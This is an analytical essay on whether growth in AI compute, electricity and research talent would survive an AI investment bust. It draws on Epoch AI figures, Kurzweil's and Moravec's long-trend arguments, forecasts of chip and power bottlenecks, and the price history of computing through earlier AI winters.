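# Whether growth in compute, energy and talent depends on the AI cycle

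## The three inputs and what it means for them to be independent of AI

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems need large amounts of computing hardware, electricity and trained people. Their use of all three has grown quickly for a long time, and whether forecasters can assume another decade of such growth depends on what drives it. Chips were getting cheaper, utilities were building power plants and universities were graduating engineers long before anyone spent much on AI, and perhaps all of this would continue without it. Or AI investment may have become so large that it pays for most of the growth. The inputs would then follow the AI cycle, meaning the rise and fall in funding, staffing and enthusiasm for AI in particular. The answer matters most if AI capability stalls, which remains hypothetical, because forecasters would then have to judge whether cheaper and more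 plentiful inputs will restart progress.

### Compute, energy and talent

Compute means both computing operations and the hardware that performs them. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Installed compute is the processing power of existing chips, which analysts usually express as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely sold AI chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, lists the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

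Installed compute is a stock and chip sales are a flow, so they respond differently to a downturn. Sales can collapse within a quarter, while the chips already in data centres keep working until they fail or are no longer worth the electricity they use. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world stock was doubling every seven months. The processing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

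Energy is usually measured as power capacity in gigawatts, the amount of electricity a site can draw at one moment. One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, cost $35 billion and has computing power equivalent to 700,000 H100s.

Talent is the hardest of the three inputs to measure. Analysts can use either the number of workers or their pay. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses pay, combining staff costs with hardware and energy costs in a single model. It charges each training run for the part of its chips' working life that the run used up, and finds that the cost of the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

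Neither count includes the research that AI systems have begun to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have climbed at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a hiring spree cannot explain why the speed-up lasted either, and reports METR's best guess that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic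 in October 2026*. But if it is even roughly right, part of the talent input now depends on compute, and a cut in compute would reduce research capacity even if no researchers lost their jobs.

### Plateau, bust and pause

Three different events could interrupt AI progress, and discussions of an "AI winter" tend to treat them as one. In a technical plateau, capability stops improving, or improves much more slowly, although the inputs are still available. In a bust, AI investment falls sharply, whatever the cause. In a pause, governments or laboratories hold back work they could have continued.

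A technical plateau is easy to confuse with a shortage of inputs. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it plausible that progress slows or plateaus before 2030 because of bottlenecks in data or energy. Only the data bottleneck would count as a technical plateau in the sense used here. An energy bottleneck would be a failure of an input, and the methods might still work well.

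No general plateau in AI capabilities had appeared by autumn 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update that, as its title states, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The strongest dissent concerns how much of this progress carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI are far shorter than benchmark trends imply and have lengthened much more slowly, though by his own account they did lengthen.

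A bust, or at least the beginnings of one, is easier to picture, because in November 2026 investors turned on AI shares. Nvidia, the dominant AI chip designer, fell from a 52-week high of $243.37 to $124.50 on 20 November, by the figures in IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. The National's *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally* (2026) puts the slump down to doubts about the returns on data-centre spending, with technology outages, the midterm elections and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership making things worse. A stall in capability is not on the list. A recession isn't either: Bomey (2026), in *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*, describes AI shares sinking despite signs of a humming economy, which is a small illustration of why the AI cycle and the general business cycle need separate names. (The separation is imperfect. Krishna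 Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI thought it no coincidence that the sell-off came while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates.)

Even so, investment has not yet fallen along with share prices. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are the five largest "hyperscalers", the companies that own most of the world's big data centres. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, they spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. But expectations had changed. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers thought at least one hyperscaler would announce a spending cut within six months.

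The demand for a pause came because capability was rising. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Voters can also restrict a single input. In that November's elections they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 American ballot measures, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). A pause on training would leave the chips and the untried ideas in place, so progress could plausibly resume with a jump once the pause ended. There is no such reason to expect a jump after a plateau.

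The events can also cause one another. Investors pay for data centres ahead of the revenue, partly because they expect better models, so a plateau would give them a reason to stop. Their confidence affects how much hardware companies can buy because the companies rely partly on borrowing. In the quarter that PYMNTS examined, the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's expects spending by the five companies and the cloud provider CoreWeave to pass $1 trillion in 2027, but that its analysts warn more expensive funding could eventually restrain them. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports that Moody's also thinks weaker confidence in AI could itself raise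 borrowing costs, especially for the smaller cloud operators and developers that depend on outside funding.

A bust can also cause capability to flatten. If interest rates or a political scandal set off a bust, laboratories would buy fewer chips, run fewer experiments and train smaller models, and capability would flatten although nobody had hit a technical limit. On a chart of benchmark scores, this would look like a true plateau. The order of events might distinguish the two. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the hyperscalers have already signed about $1 trillion of leases on data centres that have yet to start. New compute should therefore keep arriving for a while after a bust, and capability should flatten late, whereas in a true plateau capability flattens first, while spending is still high. This test is imperfect because investors may sell when they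 expect a plateau, before capability has flattened.

### A stable trend need not be an insulated one

A stable input trend is easy to confuse with an insulated one. A stable trend has kept to about the same rate, while an insulated trend would continue at about the same rate if AI investment collapsed.

Training compute is the clearest example of an input that has grown steadily but still depends on AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering 2010 to May 2024, found growth of 4 to 5 times a year and recommended that range as a baseline for the future, before accounting for bottlenecks. But most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from increased spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*,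 and that money was spent on AI.

A trend can also be unstable but insulated. If chip progress slowed because transistors were nearing a physical limit, it would slow by the same amount with or without an AI industry.

A time series can establish whether an input's growth is stable. Insulation means that the growth would continue if the AI money disappeared, and a record from years when that money kept growing offers very little evidence of this, however steady the input's growth was. The evidence has to come from earlier downturns or from tracing who pays for chip factories, power stations and doctorates.

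### Spending times price-performance

One piece of arithmetic helps to separate the part of compute growth that AI money obviously supplies from the part that might survive without it. Price-performance is the processing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. The compute bought in a year is therefore

compute bought = spending × price-performance.

This is an identity, true by definition. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

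ln(growth in compute) = ln(growth in spending) + ln(growth in price-performance).

Price-performance's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. (Why logarithms? If budgets double and chips triple in value for money, compute grows sixfold, and logarithms split the six in a way that doesn't depend on which change comes first.)

If frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and price-performance by 1.49, the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI chips since 2023, then cheaper computing accounts for about 25% of the growth on a log scale (ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.399 / 1.609). Larger budgets and longer runs account for the rest, a factor of 3.36 a year. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, which would imply compute growth of 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the assumed factor of 5.

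A laboratory that runs the same chips for six months instead of three doubles its training compute without buying more chips. Epoch AI has also split the growth by physical cause, and found that each year chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, more chips for two fifths and longer runs for a third. Chip speed is different from price-performance, since a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price provides no more compute per dollar. The quarter from chip speed therefore matches the quarter from price-performance partly by luck. The growth from longer runs can't last, because at 1.53 times a year a three-month run becomes a two-year run within five years.

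The 25% is a rough estimate, because its two inputs cover different sets of chips. The 5 times figure covers the chips that trained a handful of frontier language models from 2020 on. The 1.49 figure covers nearly all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, including those used only to serve customers, and is based on their theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for both figures are also wide, and pairing their extremes gives a share from 17% to 37%. An older estimate, in which price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, gives about 18%.

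Epoch AI's sales data cover both spending and performance per dollar for the same chips, so we can repeat the calculation on a single set of chips. In 2025 dollars, spending on them rose from $38.9 billion in 2023 to $120.3 billion in 2024 and $196.0 billion in 2025. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

| Figures used | Growth in compute | Growth in price-performance | Share from price-performance |
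|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute; AI chips sold since 2023 | 5× a year | 1.49× a year | 25% |
| Frontier training compute; older 2.46-year doubling | 5× a year | 1.33× a year | 18% |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2024 | 3.8× | 1.23× | 15% |
| AI chips sold, 2024 to 2025 | 3.1× | 1.91× | 57% |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 11.8× over two years | 2.35× over two years | 35% |

Over the two years, price-performance accounted for about a third, which is close to a quarter given the uncertainties. But its share differed widely between the two years, because price-performance improves in spurts as buyers move to a new generation of chips. "A quarter" is therefore best read as an average over several years.

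The identity also gives a first estimate of what a bust would do. If AI budgets stopped growing and price-performance kept improving at its current rate, the compute bought each year would grow 1.49 times instead of several times over. If budgets halved and stayed there, price-performance would have to double before annual purchases returned to their old level, which would take 1.7 years at the recent rate or about two and a half at the older one. Both results assume that chips would keep improving at the same rate after AI budgets stalled or halved. The identity can't test that assumption, because it adds the two growth rates without showing whether one drives the other.

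## Three views on what drives the inputs

Forecasters disagree about whether spending drives price-performance, and they disagree similarly about power and people. They hold roughly three views. The long-trend view is that many industries support the growth of computing, electricity and education, so an AI bust would barely affect it. The AI-money view is that AI companies now pay for so much of the growth that most of it would stop without them. The limits view is that shortages of chip factories, power plants and researchers will slow growth in these inputs around 2030 even if funding continues. Hardly anyone holds just one of these views, and some of the best evidence for the AI-money view comes from a writer who mainly stresses limits.

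### The long-trend view

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has made the best-known case that computing improves along a path of its own. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. Integrated circuits account for only the last part of this record. Earlier machines used electromechanical parts and relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors. Kurzweil argues that each of these technologies followed an S-curve, in which progress started slowly, sped up, and then flattened as the technology approached its limits. Each time, engineers had a successor ready, and computing as a whole kept getting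 cheaper.

He explains this by feedback. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so each improvement speeds up the next. His essay includes a small model with three quantities: V, the computing speed that a dollar buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, yearly spending on computation. Speed per dollar is proportional to knowledge. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing that people buy, which is spending times speed per dollar:

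V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting one equation into the other gives the rate at which price-performance improves:

(1/V) dV/dt = c₁c₂N

This is an extreme case of Wright's law, the hypothesis that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In this case, the cost halves. If spending is constant, price-performance grows exponentially. If spending grows, the growth rate rises too, which is how Kurzweil explains the shrinking doubling times. If spending falls, progress slows but does not reverse, because engineers still know how to build the latest generation of chips.

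Kurzweil's model also needs money to sustain the trend, and an AI bust would do little harm only because N includes everyone's spending on computing. Suppose AI companies account for a share s of that spending and cut their budgets by a fraction f. The growth rate then falls by the fraction s × f. If AI companies bought 5% of the world's computing, losing all their spending would reduce the growth rate by a twentieth. If they bought half, halving their budgets would reduce it by a quarter. As long as s is small, the model supports the argument, often made by people who hold the long-trend view, that no single customer can stop the trend because many industries pay for cheaper computing.

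Kurzweil's claims about history go further than his model. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, he says that the rate "is not affected by anything that's happening, including wars". A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, says the same of the Great Depression and finds "absolutely no coupling to the economy". Kurzweil gave the end points of his graph to Science Friday, an American radio programme: 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939, and 135 billion for the latest machine. That is about 54 doublings, or roughly one every year and a half up to 2023.

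The long-run average hides changes of pace. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that doubling times were shrinking, but the graph in his *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical blog essay, points out that the computers of 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of his forecast for that year. The comparison may be unfair, since his forecast assumed that calculations for neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Still, a trend insulated from the AI cycle has to keep roughly its old rate, and a graph can show computing always getting cheaper without showing that the rate has held.

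The roboticist Hans Moravec tied progress in AI directly to hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that a machine would need 100 million MIPS to match the brain. Extending the price trend, he expected such power in cheap machines in the 2020s. His emphasis on hardware was a minority opinion for much of his career. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

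Moravec credits competition for the steady improvement in computers. Manufacturers came to expect a doubling every two years, and those that fell behind lost business. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips were about to reach physical limits, partly because the details on them were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Research laboratories had had solutions for years, and manufacturers put enormous resources into them once the need became acute. But Moravec's figures don't fit the claim that wars make no difference. Calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, and a dollar bought a million times more of it between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to about two. Moravec links the change to the electronic computers that appeared during the Second World War.

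His best evidence that computing is insulated from the AI cycle comes from the decades when AI had little money. Between 1960 and 1990, he writes, general computer power grew 100,000-fold, while the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. Budgets were tight and more research groups shared them, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1960s a good fraction of 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars. A workstation with 1 MIPS cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was as fast. After that the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. AI's tight budgets had not held computing back, so AI researchers could later use thirty years of accumulated progress.

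Kurzweil also sees long trends in energy and talent. He told Bessemer that renewable electricity generation was growing exponentially and would pass 100% of demand within ten years. In the 2001 essay he noted that American spending per school pupil had risen tenfold in 120 years and that the number of college students had risen a hundredfold. AI companies certainly did not cause these trends. The trends are also much less specific to AI than the computing trend, because few graduates become AI researchers and growth in solar power worldwide does not guarantee any particular data centre a grid connection.

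### The AI-money view

Someone who holds the AI-money view can accept every point on Kurzweil's graph and still object to extending the line. To extend it, a forecaster needs to know why computing became cheaper and whether that reason still applies. If the customers who pay for new chips have changed, the eighty years of data may come from a market that no longer exists.

The customers do seem to have changed. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, updated October 2026), an article for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the leading AI chips, until recently used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. AI chips now take about half. AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production because manufacturers were switching capacity from other customers to AI. The AI share can double only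 once more, and after that AI chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

The same figure gives a rough idea of how much price-performance now depends on AI spending. If s in Kurzweil's model is now about a half, halving AI budgets would slow the improvement by a quarter, from 49% a year to about 35%. TSMC's advanced capacity is an imperfect stand-in for all spending on computing, so s could be well above or below a half. But it is clearly no longer close to zero, where it was in the years Moravec describes.

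Budgets affect compute even more directly. Cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute, so most of that growth would be at risk even if the AI cycle had no effect on price-performance. Moravec's history also fits this view, because AI programs gained almost no speed from better computers while their owners had little money to spend.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec, in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher. Cheaper chips improve the median researcher's computer without a bigger budget. But a training run five times larger than last year's needs a much bigger budget, because chips don't become five times cheaper in a year. If progress now depends on the largest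 runs, Moravec's reassuring history is a poor guide to what would happen after a bust.

Those budgets depend on expected revenue, which has so far grown quickly. 80,000 Hours puts the income of frontier AI companies at around $100 billion a year, after growth of 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x so far in 2026. Todd also writes that this growth could end if AI became superhuman at tasks with clear answers, such as much of mathematics and programming, but remained poor at long projects with vague goals. Once companies had automated the clear tasks, revenue would stop growing. Open-source models would catch up with the best commercial ones and reduce profit margins, and AI companies would find it much harder to keep increasing their investment.

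If such a plateau caused a bust, the bust would slow growth in the inputs that might have ended the plateau, though it might not stop that growth completely. Todd thinks that if revenue growth ended today, investors might not want to fund even a $10 billion training run, but that enough companies have clusters of nearly the right size for one of them to try it anyway.

AI companies compete directly for power and people too. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if their sales stay at the current level. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the staffs of Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled over the same period. The companies hired people who would otherwise have worked on something else, since a slight yearly increase in computer science graduates couldn't have supplied that growth.

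The weak point in this argument is the assumption that nobody else would pay for this growth if AI companies stopped. Phone makers filled TSMC's most advanced factories before AI companies did, and presumably they still want better chips. Perhaps AI companies have outbid them, and a bust would let phone makers return at lower prices. Price-performance might then keep improving almost as fast, although AI laboratories would own far fewer chips than they had planned. The evidence for dependence on AI money is very strong for the quantity of compute AI companies buy, but much weaker for the price.

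### The limits view

Todd expects the inputs to slow even if AI keeps booming, probably between 2028 and 2032. One bottleneck is lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Advanced chip factories depend on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, and 80,000 Hours suggests that even at full capacity it might make only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, the computing power available for AI would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or roughly 50% a year. It now triples every year. The slowdown would lengthen the time needed for a tenfold increase from about two years to nearly six.

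This changes the estimate of how much a bust would slow growth in computing power. On Todd's figures, if a boom after 2029 used every machine ASML could make, the output of new computing power would grow by 56% a year. If chip production stayed flat, efficiency alone would still increase it by 30% a year. That difference is much smaller than the difference between a bust and today's tripling, so a forecaster who extends the boom of 2023 to 2026 into the 2030s, and then subtracts a bust from it, will overstate the slowdown.

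Electricity and people could run short as well. Another tenfold increase in AI chips after 2028 would raise their share of American electricity to 40% or more. Todd also argues that each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress in algorithms requires a research workforce that grows exponentially. He thinks companies can sustain this growth until the end of the decade but will probably struggle in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then. If growth in both compute and the workforce slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

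More spending could ease some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years was only $150 billion, and it could grow much larger if AI brought in trillions of dollars. Todd therefore describes a race between revenue and bottlenecks, and his limits depend partly on how quickly spending can expand supply.

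In an article for Epoch AI with figures up to mid-2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that investors' caution is a reason to expect slower growth in compute. The second phase of Colossus required nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times more. Nobody knows whether that investment would be profitable, so investors are likely to expand in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and see what the resulting products earn before funding the next step.

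How long they wait depends on lead time, which Edelman and Ho define as the time between planning a new model and deploying it. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. As the scale grows, it has to buy chips, then build data centres and power plants, and eventually wait for new chip factories.

| What the laboratory needs | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
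| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, they estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They apply this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute by their estimate and was expanding it 2.2 times a year. To reach $1 trillion it would have to multiply that stock by 67. At the existing pace this would take

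ln 67 / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years,

which gives a date around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect the trillion-dollar cluster around 2035.

Why does a year per tenfold increase produce a delay of five years, when $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases? The delays accumulate. Growth of 2.2 times is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34), so each such step makes lead times 0.34 years longer. Every later step then has to wait out the longer lead time. Edelman and Ho don't spell out a formula, but on this simple reading the total delay over 5.3 steps is

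0.34 × 5.3² / 2 ≈ 4.8 years,

which matches their date. The result is sensitive to the delay per tenfold increase. Their article gives it as about a year in one place and eight months in another, and they also call four months plausible. With four months, the same calculation puts the trillion-dollar cluster at about 2032.

Growth in training compute need not slow at the same time as growth in the total stock of compute, because a laboratory can devote more of its chips to training. Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another year or two. It would leave researchers fewer chips for experiments, so new algorithms would probably arrive more slowly.

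They raise two objections to their own argument. Investors might not need to wait for a product if benchmarks became better at predicting economic value, and builders might shorten the lead times, as xAI did when it completed the first Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the more typical one to two years. Since they wrote, companies have been less patient than they assumed. The hyperscalers have signed data-centre leases that have yet to start, long before anyone can measure the returns, and in January 2026 the world's stock of AI compute was still more than tripling each year. But the fall in AI shares in November suggests that some investors now want to see returns first.

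An older forecast focused on hardware limits. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the ten to get 0.4%. Their lowest figure, 16%, was for running the equivalent of a human worker for under $25 an hour. They gave a massive expansion of chips and power a 46% chance. They also gave a 95% chance of avoiding a severe depression, but their list has no entry for a bust confined to AI.

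Their deadline is far off, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but the early evidence goes against its hardware part. Annual sales of AI computing power rose almost twelvefold between 2023 and 2025. Todd also reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years. A few years of growth can't show that factories and power plants will keep up until 2043, and Todd himself expects bottlenecks soon. Still, the growth since 2023 is a reason to be cautious about the dates forecasters give for limits, because investment can delay even a real limit past the date they expect.

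### Where the views part

The main support for the long-trend view is that the trend has persisted so far, but how well that predicts the future depends on how closely the old market for computing resembles the present one. AI's lean decades show only that computing could advance without AI when AI was a tiny customer. A closer test would be a period in which chip makers lost one of their largest customers, or in which spending on computing fell across the board. If price-performance kept improving at the same rate through such a period, s would matter less than Kurzweil's equations imply.

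A second disagreement concerns who would pay for the next generation of chips. Other buyers, such as phone makers, might take up the capacity that AI companies gave back, so AI's share of current orders isn't enough to answer this. It is less clear whether those buyers would also finance the development of better chips on the present schedule. If they would, a bust would leave AI laboratories with smaller budgets but steadily cheaper computing. If they wouldn't, both terms in the identity for compute would shrink.

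Utilities built power plants before AI, and a plant can serve other customers if an AI company cancels its order. But a utility that expects less demand may also cancel plans for a new one. The exponential growth in renewable power that Kurzweil describes would help AI only if the electricity were available where and when companies wanted to train models.

Researchers, unlike chips and power plants, can leave the field. Poor funding doesn't always make them go. Moravec describes entire careers spent on 1-MIPS computers, and the number of AI research groups had grown by the early 1980s even though there was little money for machines. But those were small academic groups with little to lose. Many of today's researchers joined companies during a boom for high pay and access to enormous clusters, and a bust could take away both. If Todd is right that the supply of researchers will start to run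 short in the early 2030s, a bust around then would drive people out when they were hardest to replace.

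## Whether computing kept getting cheaper through earlier downturns

AI has gone through two long funding droughts since 1970, and chip makers have also had slumps. Computing kept getting cheaper through all of them, though not always at the same rate. It is harder to tell which of those downturns resembles an AI bust closely enough to be a useful guide.

### The long record

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses data on 253 computing devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus expressed each device's speed as a multiple of the speed of a person calculating by hand. No single test worked for every device, so he linked the results of several. He used addition time for the early calculators, a formula that also counts memory and word length for computers up to about 1975, and modern benchmark programs for later computers. Most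 of the cost of a calculation is the cost of owning the machine, which he calculated by assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

On this measure, computing became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall in cost came after 1944, the most likely year for the break in the trend. The table gives his estimates by period, with doubling times calculated from them.

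| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Price-performance doubled every | AI winters and chip slumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | No clear trend | |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | First AI winter |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | Chip slump of 1985; second AI winter |
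| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | Chip slump of 2001 |

The first row conflicts with Kurzweil's claim that the Great Depression did not affect the trend. Kurzweil has a doubling every three years, while Nordhaus finds almost no improvement before 1945, though he warns that his early figures may contain large errors. If Nordhaus is right, we can't use the Depression to judge whether downturns interrupt the trend, because there was hardly any trend at the time.

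After 1945, the rate at which computing got cheaper varied by a factor of more than three from one decade to another. A downturn's effect on the rate would have to be larger than these ordinary swings to be detected confidently. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, and rejected a constant exponential rate in all six. The data were consistent with doubling times that kept shrinking.

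In this century they have lengthened. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching processors' benchmark scores to their prices. They did this separately for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. They report their rates as base-10 logarithms, which convert to these doubling times:

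| Period | CPU price-performance doubled every | GPU price-performance doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | No data |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year figure is an average of four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015. The other three average a doubling every 7.7 years, which is still very slow by historical standards. Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but by their estimates CPU progress had already slowed by more than half after 2005. They also chose 2005 and 2015 as breakpoints in advance, so their results can't show exactly when either slowdown began.

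The GPU figures come from a dataset that Epoch AI assembled by merging two older ones, removing duplicates, and discarding cards from before 2006 because it could not verify their performance. The dataset covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The 2.46-year doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their speed per dollar, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.24 to 2.72 years. The 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but the interval is so wide (1.54 to 3.13) that the difference may be chance. The GPUs with the best value for money in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

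These figures imperfectly measure what AI laboratories get for their money. They leave out electricity and cooling, and they use theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Modern AI training mostly uses less precise, faster arithmetic, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about a similar series. A single line fitted to fifteen years also averages over any bad years, so the narrow interval around 2.46 is not evidence that downturns had no effect.

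### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. In Britain, it followed a 1973 report in which the mathematician James Lighthill judged that AI had failed to deliver on its promises. In the United States, the military's research agency cut back its open-ended grants. The second winter lasted from about 1987 to 1993, after companies lost patience with expert systems, which were programs that applied handwritten rules. Historians date the winters differently, but about six years is a reasonable estimate for each.

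If AI funding had affected the price of computing, the price should have fallen more slowly during both AI winters. In Nordhaus's series, the first winter was mostly in the postwar decade with the slowest decline, and the second was in the decade with the fastest. Nordhaus could not establish what caused the slow decline of the 1970s, and a second method he tried suggests that it began earlier. AI is very unlikely to have caused it, since the few university and corporate laboratories working on AI bought a tiny share of the world's computers.

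That tiny share also makes the AI winters poor evidence that computing could keep getting cheaper through an AI bust now. Even if spending fully determined progress, as in Kurzweil's model, losing a customer with 1% of the market would have slowed progress by only 1%. That change would be too small to detect in data where the rate varies by tens of percentage points between decades.

Companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. Their market collapsed in 1987, largely because ordinary workstations from companies like Sun Microsystems could run Lisp programs about as well for much less money. Cheaper computing therefore helped cause an AI bust. General-purpose computers kept improving afterwards, but development of the specialised machines largely ended. In a modern bust, phone and games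 chips could likewise keep improving while companies stopped designing chips that are useful only for AI.

AI's use of compute depended less on AI budgets in those years than it does now. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as hardware was improving. With the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, the doubling time fell to about six months. The paper dates a third era from late 2015, when companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than other models of the time. Compute for these larger models doubled about every ten months.

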